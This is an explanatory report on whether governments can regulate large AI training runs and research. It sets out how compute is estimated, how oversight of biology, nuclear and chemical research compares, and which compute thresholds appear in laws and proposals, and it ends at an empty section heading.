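# Can governments regulate AI research and large training runs as they regulate other research?

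## What regulating AI research and training runs would mean

Regulation of AI development is government control over how companies and researchers make AI models. It differs from regulation of AI use, which governs what people do with a finished model. Regulation of development mainly covers training runs, the computations that produce or improve a model, though some proposals extend it to research that makes training runs more effective. Governments already license, inspect, fund with conditions and sometimes halt research in biology, medicine and nuclear technology. Since 2023, people have disputed whether governments could do the same for AI. Much of the dispute depends on how many calculations, how many chips, how much time and how much electricity it takes to train a model.

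### How developers make a large model

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training is the search for good values of those numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model as tokens (words or fragments of words). The model predicts each next token, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to improve its predictions. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts.

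A model fresh from pretraining can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further, mainly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or pieces of code and the software rewards good results. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants, and that pretraining loss does not measure any of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that earlier gains came mostly from bigger pretraining runs, but that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from the later training and from letting models compute for longer while they answer.

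Developers carry out such large training runs because of the results of an experiment with small ones. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many language models of different sizes and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, data and computation. When they divided the computation well between model size and data, loss was proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the number of operations, so ten times the computation lowered the loss by about 11 percent. The improvement was small but predictable, so developers could plan around it.

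### How much computation a run takes

Compute is the general word for computing power, whether one counts chips, operations per second or total operations. For the size of a training run the usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. (Confusingly, chip makers use nearly the same abbreviation for operations per second.)

A short formula gives the total. To process one token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2N operations for a model with N parameters. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, another 4N. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, and a run over D tokens takes

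C ≈ 6ND.

Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta disclosed so much about it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports that the model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is also the figure Meta states. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, compares this with a more detailed calculation that includes the extra computation needed for very long texts. That calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of about 6 percent.

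Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters on any given token, so N should count only those active parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists a model named Trinity Large with 400 billion total parameters, 13 billion of them active, and 17 trillion training tokens. Its training took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count for N would give a figure 30 times too high.

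A second method calculates the same quantity from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the length of the run, and the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves. Erben and colleagues put that fraction between 20 and 60 percent for language models. They recommend the hardware method to regulators because it works for any training technique and does not require a company to reveal its model's design. Neither method is exact, but the two results usually agree to within a factor of two where companies have published enough to try both.

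### What a run looks like from outside

Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of nearly 10^15 operations per second in the number format most common for training. Meta got about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second from each H100 when it trained Llama. At that rate, one H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. Dividing a training run's total operations by that figure gives the number of H100s needed to finish it in 100 days.

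| Size of run | H100s needed for 100 days | Electricity at 1 kW per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 3 | 3 kW |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.29 MW |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1-405B) | 11,000 | 11 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 29 MW |

The more chips a developer uses, the less time a training run takes. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s, which at this speed would finish the Llama run in about 67 days. A developer with 29,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a day. Newer chips are faster, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents before adding them up.

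The electricity figures are rough, and probably low for a whole site. They assume one kilowatt per H100, which allows for the chip's own 700-watt rating and its share of the server around it. The research group Epoch AI estimates a higher peak demand. It multiplies the chips' rating by 1.82 to cover other computing equipment, which gives 37 MW for 29,000 H100s. Cooling and power losses would raise the building's total to about 52 MW, using the peak overhead factor of 1.4 that Epoch AI applies to frontier data centres.

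A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes hardware on an industrial scale, but only a small share of what the industry owns. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the world total at roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered, and the 29,000 needed for such a run are about 0.2 percent of that. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

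The hardware for a training run of 10^24 FLOP could fit in a room. The run would use 290 chips, which would fill about 18 racks at 16 chips per rack, as Meta housed them.

### Four things a government might regulate

"Regulating AI" can refer to at least four activities, and a rule that suits one may be useless for another.

Rules on the use of AI are the most familiar kind. They might specify what a bank may do with a model when deciding on loans, or what a hospital must check before using a model to read scans. In *Regulating AI Development*, a working paper for the Hoover Institution, the physicist Steven Koonin (2026) accepts that such regulation is workable and already under way. He objects that its apparent ease lends credibility to controlling development, which he considers a different and much harder problem.

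A developer releases a model by making it available to others, either as a paid service on its own computers or as a file of parameters that anyone can download. Nobody can recall a downloadable model once copies are in circulation, which is one argument for inspecting models before release. But a rule that applies only at release would not cover a model that a company uses only internally, for instance in its own research.

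Large training runs happen before the model exists. Most proposals for controlling AI development target them because they are the stage where hardware is most concentrated.

AI research is the search for better methods, such as new model designs, better data and cheaper ways to train. Koonin treats frontier research and large-scale training as one thing to regulate, but they can require very different amounts of computation. Before the main Llama run, Meta's team trained a series of small models to find out how large the final one should be. Those experiments used between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP each. The smallest would take one H100 about four hours, and the largest took less than a three-thousandth of the computation of the final run. The team used the results to predict that a model of 402 billion parameters would make the best use of its computing budget, and it built one of 405 billion.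 Koonin writes that a credit card and a cloud account are enough to develop capable AI. He is right about experiments of that size, but much less so about a run that uses 29,000 chips for 100 days.

Training and research are hard to separate inside a company. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies publish how they divide their compute. Their example is an invented company that uses 19 percent of its compute to serve customers and 64 percent for "capabilities R&D", which includes training runs, experiments on algorithms and data, and the company's own AI systems when they assist with either. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that they cannot define this category precisely. A rule that covered only training runs would miss part of that 64 percent, while covering all of it would require someone to judge the purpose of each experiment.

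### From reporting to a ban

The rules that people propose for development also differ greatly in strength.

The mildest form of regulation is a reporting rule, under which the developer may go ahead but must tell the government. The European Union already has one. Developers must notify the European Commission when they are developing a model "with systemic risk", according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, and the amount of training compute is one of the tests for that label. Balwit, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity in the magazine Asterisk in 2023, suggested a fuller version in which anyone with a large number of chips would register each training run in advance, describing the planned model, the safety measures, the test results of its predecessor and the tests planned for the new one.

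Under licensing, a developer cannot proceed until the regulator gives permission. A licence can apply to the company, a data centre, a single training run or the release of the finished model. The United States has so far chosen not to require licences. Koonin notes that an executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary sharing of models with federal evaluators and expressly provided that it could not be read as authorising mandatory licensing.

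A cap forbids training runs above a certain size, no matter who the developer is or how careful they are. The limit can be fixed, such as at 10^26 FLOP, or it can change over time. One standard that Balwit suggested as a possibility would let each new model exceed the last one verified as safe by no more than a set amount, so that unexpected abilities emerge in smaller steps.

A pause, or moratorium, stops a defined kind of work for a time. The best-known proposal, made in an open letter in March 2023, was for a six-month pause on training any model more powerful than the leading one at the time. A pause needs a condition for ending it, either a date or some finding about safety, and much of the debate over pauses is about that condition. A permanent ban has no such condition and is the only one of these rules meant to prevent the work from ever happening.

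This order is only approximate. A cap far above anything developers plan to build would restrict nobody, while a licensing office that refused every application would amount to a ban. The practical demands also do not rise in step with severity. Even a reporting rule fails if a company can hide a run, so the regulator needs a way to find undeclared runs however strict the rules are, though stricter rules give companies more incentive to hide them.

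### What "feasible" can mean

People who call such rules feasible or infeasible are often answering different questions.

The technical question is whether an inspector could find the chips, determine what they are computing and have the computation stopped. Balwit and Koonin disagree on this. Balwit argues that advanced chips are easy to track because fewer than two dozen factories in the world can make them, and they leave the factory with unique numbers that are hard to remove. Koonin replies, in effect, that knowing where the chips are does not reveal what they are doing, because a data centre training a language model looks from outside much like one forecasting the weather.

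A regulatory method may work in a demonstration, but an agency with too few engineers may still be unable to use it. Erben and colleagues cite aggressive projections in which hundreds of models pass 10^25 FLOP by 2026, and warn that enforcement authorities could run short of people to assess them. Balwit thinks enforcement would also have to happen within weeks or months, and notes that the American antitrust case against the Bell telephone company took about a decade.

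There is also the political question of whether governments would adopt the rule and keep it, which two of Koonin's three objections address. He argues that states abandon agreements that make them lose military or economic advantage, and that doctors, farmers and software developers who benefit from AI would pressure any government that tried to restrain it until it gave in.

The answers to these questions affect one another. A state that cannot check on its rivals has less reason to accept a limit itself, and a legislature that badly wants a rule can pay for more inspectors and better instruments. Still, evidence on one question does not settle the others. Koonin could be right about farmers and oncologists without that making data centres any harder to inspect. Even if a parliament voted unanimously to forbid unlicensed AI experiments of every size, its inspectors would still have to find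 a single chip rented for an afternoon.

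## How governments control other hazardous research

Some biology research is as hard to detect from outside as work on a single rented chip. A graduate student with a freezer and an incubator can alter a bacterium without anyone in the next building knowing. Governments have still controlled parts of biology for half a century, and they also control reactor fuel, nerve agents and experiments on people. They use licences, criminal law, treaties and conditions on grants, and scientists have voluntarily stopped work a few times. Nearly all of these controls have failed at some point, and the reasons they failed matter for AI as much as the successes do.

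### Conditions on public money

By 1973 biochemists could join DNA from different species and copy the result inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Some worried that the bacteria might spread genes for antibiotic resistance, or genes from tumour viruses, outside the laboratory. The following year eleven scientists published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking researchers everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One was building plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria can exchange) that would give bacteria resistance or toxin genes they did not already have. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to anything that could copy itself in bacteria. For experiments with ordinary animal DNA, they asked only for careful thought. They conceded that they were acting on "potential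 rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The letter covered only a few kinds of experiment and proposed an international meeting early the next year to decide what to do next.

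That meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with about 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists. The participants decided, though not unanimously, to restart the work under strict rules. They also adopted the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned this principle into its Guidelines in mid-1976. The Guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks and showers on exit (P4), and three levels of biological containment. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

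Congress passed no law to back the Guidelines. The NIH could enforce them because it funded the great majority of recombinant DNA projects and could stop paying. It still enforces them this way, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose its awards. Under NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, an institution that takes NIH money for recombinant DNA research must apply the Guidelines to all such research it conducts, including projects that others fund. The institution's own biosafety committee is the first check. The current edition of the Guidelines, NIH (2024), grades experiments by hazard. A few need the approval of the NIH director, many need the local committee's approval, some need only a notice to the committee when work begins, and others are exempt.

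A company with no NIH money could ignore the NIH Guidelines, which only invite such companies to comply voluntarily. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance that applied the Guidelines to everyone in the city.

An early test of the penalties came in 1980. Martin Cline, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), had waited about a year for his university's ethics committee to decide on a plan to treat sickle-cell patients with genetically altered blood cells. That summer he went ahead with patients in Israel and Italy, using recombinant genes that he had not mentioned in his Israeli application. The Israeli reviewers had asked both UCLA and the NIH beforehand whether the Guidelines covered the plan. The NIH withheld $162,283 in continued funding for one of his grants and put conditions on the others. The Departmental Appeals Board upheld the decision in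 *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982). The NIH had enforced its grant conditions on work in hospitals that no American official could inspect, but only after the patients had received the cells.

The ethics committee that Cline had not waited for is part of a parallel system that Congress set up in 1974. Two years earlier, the press had revealed that government doctors left Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, with untreated syphilis for decades to study the disease. At institutions with federal funding, an ethics committee must approve each study on people before it starts. The institution signs an assurance that it will follow the rules, and a federal office can suspend that assurance. In July 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study, the office halted nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins University for several days.

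The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can halt a trial regardless of who funds it, because a developer needs the agency's permission to test an experimental drug on people. In January 2000, four months after a teenager died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, the FDA suspended all eight trials at the institute that ran the trial, as Halim reported in *Gene Therapy Institute Faces Uphill Battle*.

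### The dispute over gain-of-function research

Funding conditions have been hardest to apply to gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen so that it spreads more easily, infects new hosts or causes worse disease. Scientists usually do this to learn which natural strains might become dangerous. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and influenza at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It asked researchers who already had grants to pause voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten of them.

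The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services set up a panel to review experiments likely to create or enhance a potential pandemic pathogen. The panel saw only a handful of projects because it depended on the funding agency to send them. NIH staff decided that a grant supporting work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, China, fell outside the definition, so the panel never reviewed it.

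Officials wrote a broader policy in 2024, and universities prepared to apply it from 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered its replacement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China. It also required agencies to suspend such research in the United States until a new policy was ready. The new policy was due within 120 days but took 441. The Chinese news site Huxiu, in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that 40 projects were under suspension, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

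The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans funding, where earlier policies required review. The ban covers research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, changing which hosts it can infect, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, and recreating an extinct pathogen. A new independent board reviews projects that only might produce such an outcome, and should give its recommendation within 90 days.

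Enforcement starts with the scientists, who must state in writing whether their project falls under the definition. The board may audit up to a quarter of the statements that say a project falls outside it. A researcher whose experiment unexpectedly produces a banned result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their current grants and up to five years of future ones, and the government can also hold their institution responsible.

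The government describes the policy as a move from regulating listed organisms to regulating by risk. Lists are easy to apply, but a researcher can avoid them by choosing an organism that is not listed. Defining restricted research by its outcome closes that loophole, but it requires scientists to predict the results their experiments are meant to discover. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long wanted tighter rules, told reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks its purpose is to frighten people away from infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the banned categories are broad enough to weaken the country's response to outbreaks, in a statement that appears in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research,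 tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

Privately funded laboratories mostly remain outside these rules. The 2025 order gave officials 180 days to write a strategy for research without federal money and to propose any legislation the strategy would need. More than fourteen months after the order, officials still left the question to a working group in a footnote to the new policy, and acknowledged that covering all American organisations would require a new statute. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must report their privately funded work of this kind every year, while those that receive none are only strongly encouraged to adopt similar procedures.

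The rules for synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from suppliers, have the same gap. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy of November 2026 that will apply in full from October 2027. Recipients of federal life-science money will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, for dangerous sequences. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised. But a supplier that sells only to private customers does not have to screen orders, and screening costs money. Bills in both chambers of Congress would require every supplier to screen.

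The NIH is also rewriting its Guidelines, 50 years after it first issued them. The draft, NIH (2026), would cover all research on biohazards, and the NIH would still enforce the Guidelines through its funding. In its request for comments, the agency asks how it might encourage institutions it does not fund to comply voluntarily.

### Licences and criminal law

A licensing law applies to researchers regardless of who funds them. The United States uses one for several dozen especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and ricin, which regulators call select agents. Any laboratory that holds them, public or private, must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture, though small amounts of the toxins are exempt. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, and government inspectors visit the laboratories.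 A little over 200 organisations are registered. Possessing a select agent without registration is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

Congress at first regulated only transfers of these agents. It extended the rules to possession after someone killed five people in 2001 by mailing anthrax spores to politicians and journalists. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist who handled anthrax legitimately at an Army laboratory, and registration does little to stop a person like that. Inspectors also miss safety failures. In 2006, Texas A&M University failed to report that a worker had caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in its laboratory. A campaigner discovered the infection the next year through public-records requests. The CDC then halted all the university's select-agent research, and the university paid $1 million. In 2015 the Army found that its Dugway Proving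 Ground, a registered site, had for years been sending out supposedly dead anthrax that contained live spores.

Britain licenses research on human embryos project by project. Under a 1990 act, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority inspects laboratories and can refuse or revoke a licence. No licence can allow researchers to keep an embryo in culture for more than 14 days, or after the primitive streak (the first sign of a body axis) appears, whichever comes first. Researchers who break this limit can face up to ten years in prison. The philosopher Mary Warnock, whose committee proposed the 14-day limit in 1984, later defended it partly because a fixed number of days is easy for anyone to apply.

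The 14-day limit barely constrained researchers for its first 25 years, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for 12 and 13 days, then stopped. Pressure to extend the limit soon followed. The main international society of stem-cell scientists dropped its absolute prohibition on longer culture in 2021, and in 2024 the British authority recommended extending the limit to 28 days. Scientists can also now grow structures from stem cells that resemble early embryos. The act does not treat these as embryos, so British researchers drew up a voluntary code for them. The 14-day rule has been clear, cheap to enforce and, as far as anyone knows, obeyed, but it was easy to obey at first and its definition of an embryo is now dated.

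Governments can also use existing criminal law to punish research that no statute specifically addresses. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade this but set no criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged He with practising medicine illegally. A court found that his team had forged an ethics approval, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. The conviction may well deter others, but it came a year after the twins were born, and several American scientists had known of the plan without making it public.

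### Voluntary halts by scientists

The 1974 moratorium has had one close successor, a 2012 pause in some experiments on H5N1 bird flu. In 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked the journals publishing the work to leave out the details. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including both team leaders, announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days to give governments and the public time to discuss them.

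The pause lasted a year. It bound only the people who signed, and it had no inspectors or penalties. The signatories decided when to end it, and in January 2013 researchers resumed work in countries whose authorities had settled the conditions for it. Both papers had been published in full by then. People still disagreed about whether the experiments were worth the risk. Less than two years later, the White House stopped funding for such experiments.

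It was easy to keep because only a few dozen laboratories had the staff, virus strains and high-containment rooms, and most of them relied on a small number of public funders. Influenza researchers also do experiments in order to publish them, so a team that continued in secret would have gained little. A company, by contrast, can profit from a better AI model without publishing anything about its methods.

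Even scientists who don't answer to shareholders have objected to safety precautions. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts how Francis Black of Yale told a meeting in 1973 that precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay progress against cancer. He thought researchers who believed in their mission should accept some risk.

### Treaties with inspection

None of these rules binds a foreign government. States have used treaties to bind one another, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has the most developed inspections. Every member except the five recognised nuclear powers must declare its nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the declaration. The agency concentrates on plutonium and uranium because a nuclear weapon requires fissile material, which takes large plants to make.

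The IAEA decides how closely to monitor nuclear material using a threshold called the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The threshold is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. These figures allow for losses in manufacture. Critics have long argued that the threshold is too high, because the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium and the US government has since said that 4 could be enough. The agency aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of separated plutonium within about a month, since a state might need only weeks to turn it into weapon parts. It allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing.

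The basic method is bookkeeping. Inspectors measure what a plant holds and calculate the material unaccounted for:

unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock.

If more material is missing than measurement error can explain, someone may have removed it. This method works well at a small site, but a large reprocessing plant might separate 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. If measurements are accurate to 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and more frequent checks.

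The system's worst failure was in Iraq, which ran a secret enrichment programme in the 1980s while inspectors regularly visited its declared material, some of it at the same nuclear complex. After the discovery in 1991, the IAEA drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places, but states can choose whether to sign it. In North Korea, enforcement failed. The IAEA's measurements in 1992 did not match the country's declaration, and North Korea refused to let inspectors see two further sites. It later left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA can only report violators to the United Nations Security Council. Koonin, who doubts that inspectors would have anything comparable to examine in AI, writes that the treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons only where the United States and its allies kept up pressure on particular states.

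Chemical weapons are harder to inspect for, because ordinary industry uses many of the same ingredients. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts chemicals into three lists by how dangerous they are and how much civilian use they have. A state may hold no more than one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals, such as nerve agents, and only for permitted purposes such as medicine or testing protective gear. For most precursors on the middle list, a plant must declare itself if it handles more than one tonne a year, and it is open to routine inspection above ten tonnes. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year of the most dangerous chemicals for research or medicine need not declare them. The negotiators accepted that they could not monitor every laboratory chemist, and set the limits to detect quantities of military importance.

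By July 2023, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had watched members of the Chemical Weapons Convention destroy every stockpile they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The treaty has been less effective against undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up some 1,300 tonnes, but investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017. The other members punished Syria under the treaty by taking away its vote in the organisation. Any member may demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none has ever done so.

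### A treaty without inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three sponsors. At about the time it joined, it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Biopreparat and military institutes developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and many Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 confirmed that the weapons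 programme existed, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

Inspections might not expose a biological weapons programme, since the equipment that grows anthrax for weapons can also make vaccines. But a case from Iraq suggests that physical evidence can still help. In the 1990s United Nations inspectors, who had unusually strong powers after the Gulf War, found that Iraq had imported about 40 tonnes of the nutrients that laboratories use to grow bacteria. This was far more than its hospitals could need, and Iraq could not say where much of it had gone. In 1995 Iraq admitted to having had a weapons programme, which the inspectors had detected largely by comparing purchases with plausible uses.

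States spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system for the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of its drug companies and defence research. States have still not agreed on an inspection system.

### How AI development compares

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists the conditions that allow a regulator to approve drugs. The regulator can identify the product, knows which firms make it, and can see when they run tests. The number of firms is manageable, and it is hard to develop and sell a drug in secret. The table applies similar conditions to the controls above and to AI, with large training runs and small experiments in separate rows.

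| Control | Public funding | Scarce material | Identifiable sites | Few actors | Shared professional norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines | Yes, for most of the work | No | Yes, mainly universities | At first | Strong |
| Gain-of-function rules | Yes | Partly: pathogen samples | Mostly | Yes | Divided |
| Select-agent licences | Not needed | Yes | Yes, by registration | About 200 organisations | Moderate |
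| UK embryo licences | Not needed | Yes: donated embryos | Yes, by licence | Yes | Strong |
| H5N1 pause | Yes, mostly | Partly: virus strains | Yes | A few dozen laboratories | Strong |
| IAEA safeguards | Not needed | Yes: plutonium, enriched uranium | Yes, if declared | Yes | Minor role |
| Chemical weapons inspections | Not needed | Partly: industry uses many precursors | Yes, above set quantities | No | Moderate |
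| Biological Weapons Convention | Not used | No | No | No | Did not restrain the Soviet programme |
| **Large AI training runs** | **No, mostly private** | **Yes: advanced chips** | **Yes: large data centres** | **Yes** | **Weak** |
| **Small AI experiments** | **Partly, at universities** | **No** | **No** | **No** | **Weak** |

The largest difference from biology is the source of funding. The NIH could govern recombinant DNA research without a statute because nearly everyone who did it wanted NIH grants. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, get their money from investors and customers. A government could attach conditions to its contracts with them, and a rule like the NIH's would cover everything a company did once it accepted any government money. But a company that disliked the terms could turn the contract down, so binding every developer would require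 a law, as it would for private pathogen research.

An agency could track advanced chips much as the IAEA tracks plutonium. But plutonium has few civilian uses, whereas millions of advanced chips do ordinary commercial work, so a count of them reveals much less. The 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium has also lasted for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change, while better algorithms steadily reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given AI capability.

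Law can create some of the conditions for oversight that AI lacks. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug trials are easy to see partly because a developer must first register the molecule. Registration also gave American regulators their list of laboratories holding select agents. Requiring large data centres to register could make AI research and training runs easier for regulators to see.

Professional norms would be slower to build. The scientists who called for a halt to experiments in 1974 and 2012 were doing those experiments themselves, and they gave up a few months of publications. The open letter of March 2023 asked competing companies to give up six months of progress on their main product, and none of them stopped.

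## Deciding which AI work a rule covers

Since 2023, legislators have mostly used the number of operations in a training run to decide which runs a rule covers. A compute threshold is the number above which a legal duty, a licence requirement or a ban applies. A nuclear treaty can define its scope in kilograms of plutonium, but no comparable unit measures the danger of an AI model, and a rule on training has to apply before the model exists. Legislators chose operations because they can be counted in advance and tend to rise with capability.

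### Why legislators chose compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, made the fullest early case for using training compute to decide which models a rule covers. They argue that compute is a rough guide to risk because more compute usually makes a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or it misbehaves. A developer can estimate how much compute a model will need before training starts, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can check the amount. Developers also have a reason not to cheat, since using less compute to stay under the threshold normally produces a worse model.

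Training runs also cost more as they use more compute. If an Nvidia H100 rents for $2 per hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million and a run of 10^24 about $1.4 million. A high compute threshold therefore keeps universities and small companies outside the rule without a special exemption.

Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use compute only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would get a closer look, including tests of what it can do, and the precautions its developer had to take would depend on the results. They conceded that compute would misclassify some models, since some large models are harmless and some small ones are dangerous. Such errors matter less in a reporting rule, which takes up some staff time for the developer of a harmless model, than in a ban, which would deprive the developer of the model.

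### The figures in laws and proposals

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their thresholds at 10^26.

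Nobody derived these compute thresholds from evidence of harm. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that no research had shown models above that threshold to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. The bill's supporters mostly meant the figure to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

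The thresholds proposed for outright bans vary more. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, while the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed a cap of 10^27 FLOP in *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

| Rule or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | H100s needed for 100 days | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | 29,000 | Revoked January 2025 |
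| The same order, biological data | 10^23 | 29 | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 2,900 | In force |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26, and $100 million of compute | 29,000 | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | 29,000 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | 29,000 | Enacted |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | 10^25 | 2,900 | In circulation, October 2026 |
| MIRI draft treaty (ban) | 10^24 | 290 | Proposal |
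| Aguirre's cap (ban) | 10^27 | 290,000 | Proposal |

The two bans' compute limits differ by a factor of a thousand. A limit of 10^24 would have banned Llama 3.1-405B, which used nearly forty times that much compute, and even Trinity Large, which used slightly more than the limit. A limit of 10^27 is close to the size of the largest runs today, so it would mainly restrict the next generation of models.

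A fixed threshold also covers more models every year, because developers keep buying more chips. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators must either oversee a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Kumar and Manning also tried a relative threshold, which covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models each year. A relative threshold would keep a regulator's workload manageable, but it would make a poor cap, because the limit would rise whenever someone trained a larger model.

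### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

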